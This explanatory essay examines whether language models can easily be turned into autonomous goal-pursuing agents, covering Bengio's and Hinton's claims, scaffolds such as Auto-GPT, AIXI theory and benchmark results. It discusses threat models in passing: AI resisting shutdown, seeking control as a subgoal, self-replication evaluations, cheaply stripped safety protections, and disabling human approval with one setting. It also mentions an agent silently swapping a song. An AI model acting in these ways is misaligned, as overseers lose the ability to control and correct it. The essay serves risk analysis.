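# Whether goal-directed autonomy is easy to add to language models

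## What was claimed in 2023, and what would make it true?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict which words are likely to come next in a document. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model trained further so that a helpful answer is the likely continuation of a question. The text a user types in is called the prompt. Between prompts the model runs no computation, and its last answer has no effect unless a person acts on it.

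An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. A chatbot asked how to get a cheaper electricity contract gives a page of advice. An agent given the same task would look up the tariffs, compare them, fill in the supplier's form and try again if the form returned an error. An agent has goal-directed autonomy if it does this over many steps, choosing its own subgoals, without a human approving each step. "Goal" here does not imply wishes or feelings.

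Since 2023, researchers have argued over how hard it is to turn a language model into a system that pursues goals autonomously. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, held that it is easy. He thought that a program called Auto-GPT had already shown this.

### The claim and its wordings

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023, Bengio wrote that the language models of the day had "little or no agency" but that people could transform them into goal-driven systems, "as shown with Auto-GPT". Auto-GPT, new that spring, repeatedly called ChatGPT and carried out the actions it returned. A month later, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* put the claim more strongly, stating that turning a non-autonomous system like ChatGPT into one with agency and goals "can be done easily". In July, in the *Written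 Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "fairly easy" to turn a question-answering system into one that can act on the internet without a human in the loop. This last claim is narrower because it mentions actions but not goals.

Other examples soon followed Auto-GPT. In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, pointed out that people had quickly adapted GPT-4, a model with no autonomy of its own, to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and use software tools, including other AI models. The version published in *Science* in May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, kept the sentence.

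Hinton had made a related point on his own in May 2023, at a conference just after he left Google. He said that people have built-in motives, such as finding food, and AI systems do not. His big worry was that sooner or later someone would "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Because getting more control helps with almost any other goal, he expected a system with that ability to make control a subgoal very quickly. In Brown's account, he added that some versions of ChatGPT could already set subgoals. The machine transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* qualifies this claim with "almost" and has him speaking of versions of ChatGPT that call ChatGPT, which fairly describes programs like Auto-GPT. Hinton predicted that somebody would give AI systems this ability,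 but he did not say how hard it would be.

### A low bar, and two ways over it

Whether autonomy is easy to add depends largely on how it is defined. Bengio defined an autonomous goal-directed intelligent entity as one that sets its own goals, attempts to achieve them and can act accordingly. This definition is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The entity's "own" goals may be subgoals of a goal that a human supplied, so a program told to find a cheaper electricity contract sets its own goal when it decides to list the suppliers first. The entity also only has to attempt its goals. Apart from the word "intelligent", which Bengio left open, nothing in the definition requires a particular rate of success. He reserved "fully autonomous" for an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, which he called the most dangerous case.

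One way to build such an entity is to put software around a language model. The software, called a scaffold, gives the model a goal, a memory, tools and a loop. Why a question-answerer is enough for this becomes clear from the formal description by Bengio in *AI Scientists*. A question-answering network of the kind he has in mind estimates

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{data}),$$

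the probability of each answer given the question and all the data available for learning. If the question contains a goal, the answer is advice. If it contains the goal and also current observations of the world, the answer can serve as the next action. Software then carries out the action, collects new observations and asks again. Nothing inside the network has to change. The network still only answers questions, and the agent is the whole arrangement.

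The other way is training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to reward more likely. After enough rounds, the system reliably does whatever brought reward in training. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* gives winning board games and cooling data centers as examples. In his FAQ, Bengio answers the objection that AI systems have no intentions by saying that most reinforcement learning systems already have goals, which their designers specify through the reward and sometimes in plain language. His case relies on training more than the fame of Auto-GPT suggests. His formal argument in May that someone could build a superintelligent agent is based on reinforcement learning and does not use scaffolds.

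In a scaffold, the goal is a line of text that a user can read and replace in seconds. After reinforcement learning, any goal is somewhere in the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a Senate forum that December that nobody could yet verify which goals such training embeds. In July he had testified in favour of strict rules or outright bans on highly advanced systems at risk of developing their own goals, with reinforcement learning as the example. In practice, developers mix the two routes. They had already used reinforcement learning to tune chatbots towards answers that human raters liked, so even the question-answering systems in the comparison were not pure text predictors.

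### Why Bengio needed the step to be easy

Bengio was quite confident that people could build superhuman "oracles", systems that answer questions and have no goals, autonomy or urge to preserve themselves. If turning an oracle into an agent were hard, the world could take the benefits of oracles and stop there. But he thought it would not be conceptually difficult to write a wrapper that used an oracle to work out how to achieve goals, and that Auto-GPT had done exactly this with ChatGPT. A capable model without goals then gives little safety, because it stays safe only while everyone with access to it refrains from wrapping it. He concluded that a recipe for safe AI is not enough and that political measures are also necessary. His argument also assumes that the same competence can serve different goals. In his Senate testimony, he compared a goal to a contract and competence to a contractor's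 ability to deliver on it, since the same firm can fulfil a different contract.

The FAQ has a small formula that shows where the claim bites. Bengio asked experts for four probabilities. $P_A$ is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford. Given that, $P_B$ is the chance that someone tells it to do something catastrophic, and $P_C$ the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. $P_D$ is the chance that existing defences hold all the same. The risk is then roughly

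$$P_A \times \bigl(1 - (1 - P_B)(1 - P_C)\bigr) \times (1 - P_D).$$

An easy step from model to agent mostly raises $P_C$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $P_B$ and $P_C$ are both 0.1. The middle term is 0.19. Raise $P_C$ to 0.9 because any of thousands of people could do it, and the middle term becomes 0.91, so the whole risk goes up almost fivefold with no change in how capable the AI is. (The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably are not. That changes the numbers and leaves the direction alone.)

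Bengio did not think that the agents of 2023 were dangerous. He considered Auto-GPT harmless because ChatGPT was not smarter than people, although, like a savant, it knew more facts than any of them. He mentioned Chaos-GPT, a joke in which someone instructed an AI to destroy humanity, and granted that the systems of the time were not competent enough to wreak havoc, but he worried about systems five or ten years later. He agreed that AI still lacked fundamental pieces, chiefly in reasoning. He also conceded that research on how systems find their own subgoals had many open questions. But he maintained that existing algorithms could find some subgoals, if not the best ones, and that GPT-4 seemed to form them implicitly.

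OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, an outside non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, which is a demanding kind of autonomy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concluded that it probably could not yet. So adding goal-directed autonomy was easy, but the resulting system could not do very much. Both can be true only if "easy" refers to something less than building a working agent of the kind people fear.

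### Three readings of "easy"

On the weakest reading, the claim is that the loop is easy to build. The relevant evidence is how much code, time and money it took to build, and whether anyone had to retrain the model. One working program from people who did not train the model themselves nearly confirms the claim. It would be false if ready-made models could not stay in a loop without a human restarting them every few steps, or if each new use required a new model. Auto-GPT is good evidence for the claim in this form, and what Bengio said in the Senate is only slightly stronger.

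A much stronger reading is that it is easy to get an agent that completes hard tasks. The existence of Auto-GPT is almost no evidence for this. Success rates on tasks of known difficulty would settle it, and a convenient scale is the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. This reading would be right if a plain scaffold around a model that answers expert questions gave a horizon of days, but wrong for the models of that time if it gave minutes, even if the loop had been quick to write.

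Later developments also matter, mainly for whether skill at answering questions carries over to acting. An oracle that always gave the right answer to "what should be done next, given this goal and these observations?" would make a superb agent by construction, but a model can be excellent at chemistry questions and poor at that one. If the tasks models can complete get longer because models improve in general, with no special effort to make them act, then the wrapper really is the easy part and Bengio's warning about future oracles stands. If those tasks get longer only because laboratories train models on multi-step tasks, at great expense, then a good question-answerer is not automatically a competent agent, and an oracle that nobody has trained to act would be somewhat safer than he feared. Both causes could also contribute, which would make the evidence harder to interpret.

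The remaining reading is that it is easy to build a system that holds to a goal. The FAQ's phrase about "agency and goals" leans towards this reading. A scaffold can paste the same goal into every prompt for a year, but the system may still not pursue it consistently. A fair test has to separate a system's abilities from its goal-directedness, meaning how fully it uses those abilities to pursue a given goal. (A weak chess player may be trying just as hard to win as a strong one.) Testers could first measure the system's abilities separately, then see whether it uses them all on a long task with obstacles, distractions and changes of wording. Steady pursuit of the goal would be evidence for the claim, while drifting off, stopping early when it could do more, or dropping the goal whenever new text in the prompt suggests another would be evidence against it. The scenarios in which an AI resists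 being switched off depend heavily on this reading, because a system that loses its goal after twenty steps will not defend it for long. Misuse requires much less persistence, because a malicious user can use a system that takes up whatever goal it is given.

### Easy for whom

Hobbyists, companies and frontier laboratories (the few firms that train the most capable models) find different things easy. Bengio had the widest group in mind. He expected that "almost anyone" could dictate a nefarious goal, since people can state goals in ordinary language. In the FAQ he contrasted nuclear material, which is hard to get, with software that anyone can download or use over the internet without a licence. A hobbyist can write a loop that runs a model, but did not make the model and cannot make it more competent. On the stronger readings, then, adding autonomy is easy for the hobbyist only because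 someone else paid to train the model.

Companies that build products on other firms' models have more options. They can connect private data and tools, and they can retrain an open model, one whose weights are public. In his December statement, Bengio noted that researchers had stripped the safety protections from Meta's open model Llama 2 with little effort and for a few hundred dollars. That figure doesn't show what adding agency would cost, because removing a model's refusals is a different job from teaching it to finish long tasks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) states that a developer may be able to build an autonomous system just by putting a general-purpose model into an input-output loop with its environment. It recommends that model providers advise their customers against building highly autonomous systems,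 or forbid it, which suggests that customers could build them.

Frontier laboratories can afford large-scale reinforcement learning as well as scaffolds, and a state could presumably pay for either. Fortune (2023) reported that when Hinton described a nightmare scenario to the BBC, he imagined Vladimir Putin giving robots the power to set subgoals. Bengio estimated in the FAQ that cutting access to superhuman AI by a factor of a thousand would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. That would work against hobbyists and small firms but do much less about the laboratories themselves. By October, Bengio and colleagues were writing that companies had already begun to develop systems that plan, act in the world and pursue goals. If one of these companies trains a model to act well and then sells access to it, the hobbyist's loop becomes a competent agent with no extra work by the hobbyist.

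## How does added software turn a chatbot into an agent?

Auto-GPT put an agent loop around the model behind ChatGPT. At each turn, the added software, called a scaffold, assembles a prompt from the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of the run so far. The model replies with text that proposes an action, such as a web search or a command for the operating system. Ordinary code finds the part of the reply that specifies the action, which programmers call a tool call, and executes it. The scaffold adds the result to the record and builds the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends the run.

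### One task in five turns

Suppose a user wants an agent to add up the amounts in a file of invoices and save the total. The agent's only tool is a shell, the program through which a computer accepts typed commands. An invented but typical run might go like this:

1. The model replies with the command that lists the files in the folder. The scaffold runs it and records the output, a single file name, `invoices.csv`.
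2. The model replies with a short Python program to add up the second column. The program crashes, because Python cannot turn the word "amount" into a number. The scaffold records the error message.
3. The new prompt contains both the failed program and the error message, which suggest that the first row of the file holds column headings. The model replies with a version that skips the first row and writes the sum to `total.txt`. This one runs and prints nothing.
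4. The model replies with a command to display `total.txt`. The output is 1240.50.
5. The model replies with the command that the prompt reserves for finished work, and the loop ends.

After the crash, the model made the correction without human help. It could do this because the next prompt included the error message, and in the text that language models learn from, an error message like that one is often followed by a fix.

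### What reaches the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe the loop formally ("harness" is another word for scaffold). At step $t$ the model produces an action

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c(s_t)).$$

Here $s_t$ is the full state of the agent, including any stored memory, and $c(s_t)$ is the part of it that the scaffold puts into the prompt. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability to every possible reply, and the sign $\sim$ means that the action $a_t$ is drawn at random according to those probabilities. An observation $o_t$, such as an error message, follows the action, and the scaffold computes the next state $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and has no subscript $t$ because they stay the same throughout the run. The agent therefore learns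 during the run only through changes to the text in its prompt.

In a run of five turns, $c$ can pass everything to the model. In a long run it can't, because a model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at one step. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the loop inside the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes one remedy. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The documentation warns that the summary may omit instructions from early in the run, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the scaffold inserts into every request. If the goal is in $s_t$ but not in $c(s_t)$, the model chooses its next action without it.

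The scaffold's settings also determine whether a human must approve each step. In Claude Code's default mode, any tool call that the developer has not allowed in advance needs approval. In another mode, the agent runs nearly all tools without asking, and Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't damage anything else. Limits on turns and spending are optional and off by default. A developer can therefore let an agent pursue a goal without step-by-step human approval by changing as little as one line of configuration.

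### Reasoning between actions

Most scaffolds ask the model to write its reasoning as well as a command. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this pattern, whose name is short for reasoning and acting. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions that affect the world and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text, ReAct lets the model choose from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. A choice from $\mathcal{L}$ is called a "thought". It doesn't affect the world or return an observation, but it stays in the context, so later actions can depend on it. For example, if the model writes "first find the director, then the director's birthplace", that plan is in its context at the next step.

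Yao and colleagues tested the combination of written thoughts and actions on PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, without any further training. For questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, they put six hand-written sample runs in the prompt and gave the model three commands, to search for an article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. The model got 27.4% of the questions right with thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone, and 29.4% when it reasoned without access to Wikipedia. On a test of checking factual claims, the combination scored highest, with 60.9% against 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. The gains were larger in a text game about household chores and on a simulated shopping site, where success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points above those of systems trained specifically for these tasks. Yao and colleagues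 also noticed a characteristic failure, in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

The reason the pattern helps is less certain. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the method's components separately on tasks such as the household game, and found that neither the alternation of reasoning and action nor the content of the reasoning explained the results. Performance depended on how closely the sample runs resembled the task at hand, and even swapping in synonyms could hurt it. If that is right, some of the competence in those early results came from the people who wrote the samples. This weakens ReAct as evidence that a loop brings out a general ability to act, though it doesn't make the loop harder to build.

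### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Nearly everything that made Auto-GPT an agent was in one long prompt, which *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces. The prompt began with the agent's role and goals, followed by a numbered list of commands, including ones to run a shell command, generate an image, do nothing, and shut the program down (`task_complete`). It then listed resources, including internet access, long-term memory and helper agents running on the cheaper model GPT-3.5. Next were instructions to review past actions, to "constructively self-criticize", and to use as few steps as possible because every command has a cost. Finally, the prompt required a reply in JSON, a rigid format that software can parse, with separate fields for the model's thoughts and for the command.

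Each turn, Auto-GPT sent the model this prompt with a selection of past events and asked which command to use next. According to a book on Auto-GPT from the publisher Packt, explaining the commands in plain text led to many errors because the model sometimes changed the syntax. OpenAI later built function calling into its models' interface, which gives developers a standard way to describe commands and get well-formed calls back. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's description, promised that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set", but also warned that it was expensive to run and might do poorly in complex real-world business settings.

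BabyAGI, from the same spring, works through a task list. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, was an investor who did not consider himself a software developer, and the published script has 105 lines of code. The user supplies an objective and a first task. The script sends the top task on the list to the model, along with the objective and relevant earlier results, and stores the answer in a database. It then prompts the model to create new tasks based on that answer, and prompts it again to put the list in order. The script repeats these steps and has no rule for stopping.

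BabyAGI chose its own subgoals, but the original version had no tools. Fortune (2023) reported that it "didn't actually execute its responses", and the *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes it as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Asked to compare electricity tariffs, it would have written a plausible comparison, stored it as the result and planned the next task from it. It received no information from outside the loop, so it had no way to detect or correct its mistakes. Other developers soon wrote versions that could carry out tasks.

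### A hundred lines and a shell

Later scaffolds could be even simpler. In 2025, a team from Princeton and Stanford built *mini-swe-agent* to see how little code a useful programming agent needs. Its agent class, which runs the loop, is about 100 lines of Python. The model's only tool is the shell, and each turn adds the model's reply and the command's result to a plain list of messages. The agent scores above 74% on a standard test of fixing real software bugs.

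The hundred-line count excludes the code that connects to a model, runs the commands and starts the program, which came to about another hundred lines in an early version. The full package also includes ready-made prompts, a tool for running many tasks at once and a viewer for past runs. The compressed file for version 2.2.8 is 102 kilobytes, while a hundred lines of Python take up perhaps four. All of this depends on a shell, an operating system and a model that other people built, but a competent programmer could write the core in an afternoon.

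*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) goes through the agent's code and reproduces a complete run. The prompt asks for a short explanation followed by exactly one command, which is the simplest form of ReAct. If a reply has no command or more than one, or if a command takes too long, the scaffold adds an error message to the record and continues. The run ends when a command's output begins with a preset phrase or when the agent reaches a limit on steps or cost.

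In the printed run, the task was to test the Collatz conjecture. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one, and repeat. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. A bonus task was to find which starting number up to a million takes longest to get there. In four turns, the model listed the folder, searched it for existing code, found none, wrote and ran a script, and sent the finishing command. The answer was 837,799, with a sequence of 525 numbers. The scaffold contains nothing about mathematics, so the method came entirely from the model.

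### From prediction to action

There is a general reason why a predictor can do this sort of work. Take a predictor that estimates how likely any event is, given what has happened so far. For each available action, ask it how likely the goal is if that action comes next, and then take the action with the highest number:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} P(\text{goal} \mid a, \text{history}).$$

The predictor doesn't need a preference between outcomes, because the $\arg\max$ that picks the action with the best predicted outcome supplies it, and a programmer can write that in one line. Bengio makes this kind of argument that an oracle is easily turned into an agent.

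The classic formal version is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, started from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI extends this to an agent that takes actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and receives perceptions $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each of which includes a reward $r$. Its predictor is

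$$\xi(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where the sum covers every program $q$ that outputs those perceptions when it gets those actions as input, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. At step $k$, with $m$ as the last step that counts, AIXI chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}).$$

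The sums average over what might happen, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. So the formula rates a first action on the assumption that the agent will also choose well afterwards. All the knowledge is in $\xi$, and the rest of the formula is routine calculation.

This takes a very large amount of computation. With only ten possible actions per step, there are $10^{20}$ different sequences of twenty actions, not counting the possible perceptions in between. AIXI is incomputable because it considers all programs. Hutter described a computable version that does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and runs for at most time $t$ per step, but its own computing time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 300 bits, the length of about 38 characters of text, the factor $2^l$ is roughly $10^{90}$.

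Acting is also riskier than predicting. Hutter wrote that active systems "cannot be reduced to induction systems", which is why AIXI needs actions as inputs and a maximisation step on top of prediction. He could bound the extra errors of his universal predictor in terms of the environment's complexity, but no such bound holds for agents. In his example, an agent's first action leads irrevocably either to heaven, with a reward at every later step, or to hell, with none. The agent has no way to know which action leads where, and unlike a predictor, it doesn't get another try if it guesses wrong.

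### Where the shortcut goes wrong

A language-model scaffold puts the goal in the prompt and takes the action the model outputs, which amounts to predicting what a capable person with this goal would do next. This takes less computation than searching through $10^{20}$ plans, but it introduces errors unrelated to computing power.

One of them shows up in a card game from Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds win for certain. Starting with hearts wins half the time, whatever follows, and anything else loses. Now train a perfect predictor on players who choose at random. After a first diamond, such players go on to win only a quarter of the time, because they must happen to pick diamonds twice more. Therefore

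$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{diamond first}) = \tfrac14, \qquad P(\text{win} \mid \text{heart first}) = \tfrac12,$$

and an agent that picks the first move with the higher number plays hearts and gives up a certain win. Imitating the winners does not help much either, since two thirds of them started with hearts. The predictions are correct for the players in the data. They are wrong for the agent, which would have played diamonds twice more. AIXI's nested maximisation avoids the mistake, at the price of the search.

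Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed a different error. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The training data show an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A predictor trained on these data without access to the expert's knowledge learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the system itself picks a box at random, it applies the same rule to its own choice:

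$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad \text{although} \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac12.$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that the action came from outside the process that generated the data, so the action is not evidence about where the prize is. An agent that treats its own choice of box as evidence would be certain of success with either box, and would see no reason to pay even a little to look inside first. In Douglas and colleagues' equivalent example for language models, a model unsure who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then reads its own guess in the context as evidence and builds on it. A scaffold puts every earlier reply back into the prompt, which gives the model many chances to make this mistake.

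Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would fix either problem, because the predictor is already right about its data. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the system's own actions as interventions, which requires knowing the causal structure of the situation. Douglas and colleagues proved that in simple, finite settings, repeatedly retraining the system on its own actions also works, and in the limit leads to the best possible behaviour. In the card game, for example, suppose each round trains the predictor on the previous agent's play, and the new agent imitates the winning runs. After the first round, the agent starts with diamonds a third of the time but always follows through, so diamonds now win every time. The odds of diamonds over hearts double each round, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1, and so on.

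This weakens Bengio's argument about oracles only to a limited extent, because an oracle that correctly predicted the effects of its own actions over whole plans would avoid both problems. A model that only predicts human text is a less reliable starting point for an agent. Chatbots fall in between, because they were tuned on human ratings of their own outputs, though these were mostly single answers and not long sequences of actions.

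### What the scaffold leaves to the model

A scaffold lets a model keep working across many steps and act on other systems, which it cannot do alone. Error recovery and coherence over long tasks seem to depend on the model as well, although Zhang and colleagues call them properties of the scaffold and not of the model. In the invoice example, the model could not have corrected the error without the scaffold's feedback. But a model that could not understand the error message would have repeated its failed attempts until the run hit a limit.

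The model has to choose each action and divide the goal into steps, even in BabyAGI, where the task list only stores the model's suggestions. Usually the model also decides when the work is finished. In mini-SWE-agent, the model sends the finishing phrase and the agent class accepts it. Claude Code ends the loop at the first reply without a tool call and normally labels the result a success, which means that the model stopped on its own, not that the answer is right. Developers can add a check at that point, such as a set of software tests, if they know how to write one for the task.

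## How well did the first agents of 2023 and 2024 work?

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, put Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Xiao (2023) reported in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* that in seven days it gained 44,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. Within a few weeks it had more than 100,000. The stars measure interest in the program, and most of the people who gave them had probably not yet got any work out of it.

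### What users got from it

Many of the early success stories came from Twitter. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, lists product research, podcast preparation, software testing and a sales-prospecting operation run with BabyAGI. But the results were often modest. New Atlas' *The insane promise* describes boasts about whole websites that were only a contact form on a coloured background. Joshua Browder, the chief executive of DoNotPay, gave Auto-GPT access to his bank account and email and reported that he was $217.85 better off. Most of that came from cancelled subscriptions, and New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay's own software had done most of the work.

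The New Atlas writer also tried four tasks. In the most successful one, Auto-GPT had to find easy campfire songs. It chose five, collected lyrics and chords, and saved them in files, though it swapped one song for another without mentioning it. Then it started over and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything, until the writer stopped it. ChatGPT with web access produced a similar list almost at once, although none of its links worked. An agent asked to design a birthday card took ten minutes to produce its starting text and three short bullet points. A third agent, looking for technology stories, almost immediately got stuck in a loop of web searches. The last one, a social media manager, wrote a bland strategy document and then got stuck in the same way.

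Xiao mentions users whose agents were still looping after a whole night. Others found that Auto-GPT presented false information as fact. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one.

Reports of the cost varied widely. Xiao's much-repeated figure of $14.40 for a small task is a calculation and not an actual bill. It assumes 50 steps, each of which fills GPT-4's context window of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of reply, at the prices of the time, one step cost

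$$6.4 \times \$0.03 + 1.6 \times \$0.06 = \$0.288,$$

and 50 steps cost $14.40. The campfire agent made 94 requests for about 45 cents, or half a cent each, because its prompts were short. Xiao's other complaint about cost holds at any price. Auto-GPT had no way to save a method that had worked, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe had to pay for the whole search again to get one for Thanksgiving.

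ChaosGPT, the joke version with instructions to destroy humanity, reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people.

### What observers expected

In his April 2023 essay *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Auto-GPT had so far accomplished almost nothing. The few positive reports, mostly about market research, described tasks that GPT-4 could do about as well without the scaffold. He predicted that such agents would remain severely limited in the short term, with neither major achievements nor major incidents. The useful ones would be less autonomous than Auto-GPT and work on bounded tasks with familiar steps, and many would stop to ask a human for help. But he expected agents to perform much better with the next generation of models, and thought versions built on GPT-5 would be more robust and "a lot scarier".

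Mowshowitz also disagreed with the writer Sarah Constantin, who argued that a dangerous agent would need an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that survive changes in how it represents the world. She did not expect either in the 2020s. He granted that Auto-GPT probably lacked robust goals, and that this might be its fatal weakness, but he thought scaffolds could supply goals about as robust as those of humans. This would be much harder than building the loop. Someone without coding experience couldn't do it in a day, but he thought years of tinkering by people all over the internet would be enough.

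Others were more optimistic about the near future. According to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post from the same period, the first BabyAGI took about three days to build and GPT-4 wrote all its code, which implied that improvements might also come more easily than expected. But a commenter who had spent a few days with BabyAGI and Auto-GPT was surprised at how hard it was to get useful multi-step work out of them. Mowshowitz had thought that loops, at least, would be easy to fix, but GPT-4 agents still repeated failed actions in tests using a version of the model from that November.

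### Shopping and household chores

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) tested Auto-GPT-style agents on WebShop and ALFWorld, which the ReAct experiments had also used. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real Amazon products. The agent gets a description, such as a faux-leather folding storage box of a certain size, and succeeds only if it buys something with the right product type, attributes, options and price. ALFWorld is a household game in which the agent has to do chores such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The paper compared the agents with smaller models trained on each test to imitate expert behaviour.

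| Agent | WebShop, 50 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for the test | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-4 beat the trained models, and its lead on WebShop was less than one purchase in 50, well within chance. Its household result was much stronger, at 65 games against 41, even though it was allowed fewer steps per game. Vicuna, an open model, couldn't produce replies in the required format. With the same scaffold, results ranged from complete failure to a clear win over specialised systems, depending on the model.

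The agents also had some help. Yang and colleagues turned each possible action into a tool. Descriptions of the tools alone led to poor results, so they added one to three examples of how to use them. When they also put five suggestions from the trained shopping model into the prompt, GPT-4's success rate on WebShop rose to 32%. This is good evidence that people could adapt a general model to a new job with little effort, but weaker evidence that the agents were competent, because the best unaided agent still failed at half of the chores and three quarters of the purchases.

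### Harder tests, with humans for comparison

Later in 2023, researchers published several tests that were closer to ordinary office work, and agents did badly on them. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks in working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for managing software projects. A task counted as complete if the agent achieved the intended result, whatever steps it took. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, and humans completed 78%.

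*GAIA*, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions with short, checkable answers that take several steps to find, often with a web search or an attached file. Humans got 92% right. GPT-4 got 15% with plugins, which gave it access to outside tools, and a person chose suitable plugins for each question. Auto-GPT worked more autonomously, choosing its own tools, and did worse. It answered about 14% of the easiest questions and almost none of the others.

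*AgentBench*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), reported more mixed results. It tested more than two dozen models in eight environments, including a computer's command line, databases, games and websites. GPT-4 had the highest overall score. It succeeded in 78% of the household tasks, which came from ALFWorld, but in only about 42% of the command-line tasks. The gap between this 78% and the 48.5% that Yang and colleagues measured shows how much a single model's result could depend on the prompt, the examples and the selection of tasks.

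SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) became the most widely used of these tests. It contains 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The system receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code so that the project's own automatic tests pass, including tests that failed before the fix. This measures whether a system can repair a known fault in a large existing program, but not whether it can decide what to build or deal with unclear requirements. In the original experiments, the best model, Claude 2, solved 2% of the problems. The models in those experiments had no agent loop. They received a selection of files and had to write the whole change in one go, so the 2% is a baseline for later agents rather than a measure of how well the agents of 2023 worked.

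Scores on these tests have risen a lot since then. In early 2025, OpenAI reported 58% on WebArena for an agent that operates a browser and 67% on GAIA for its research agent. Both scores closed about two thirds of the original gap to humans. Developers now mostly report results on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller selection of SWE-bench problems that people have checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Mini-SWE-agent's score of over 74% is on this selection.

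### Could an agent keep itself running?

The experiments most relevant to Bengio's argument tested autonomy itself. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, had tested GPT-4 before its release and later became an independent organisation called METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals asked how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, make copies of themselves and adapt to new problems without human help. They built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks that drew on these abilities, from simple file searches to setting up an open language model on a new server.

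The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests couldn't rule out such abilities in agents of the near future. Partial progress is hard to interpret because an agent that completes nine of ten necessary steps has failed, but the next model may need only a small improvement to succeed.

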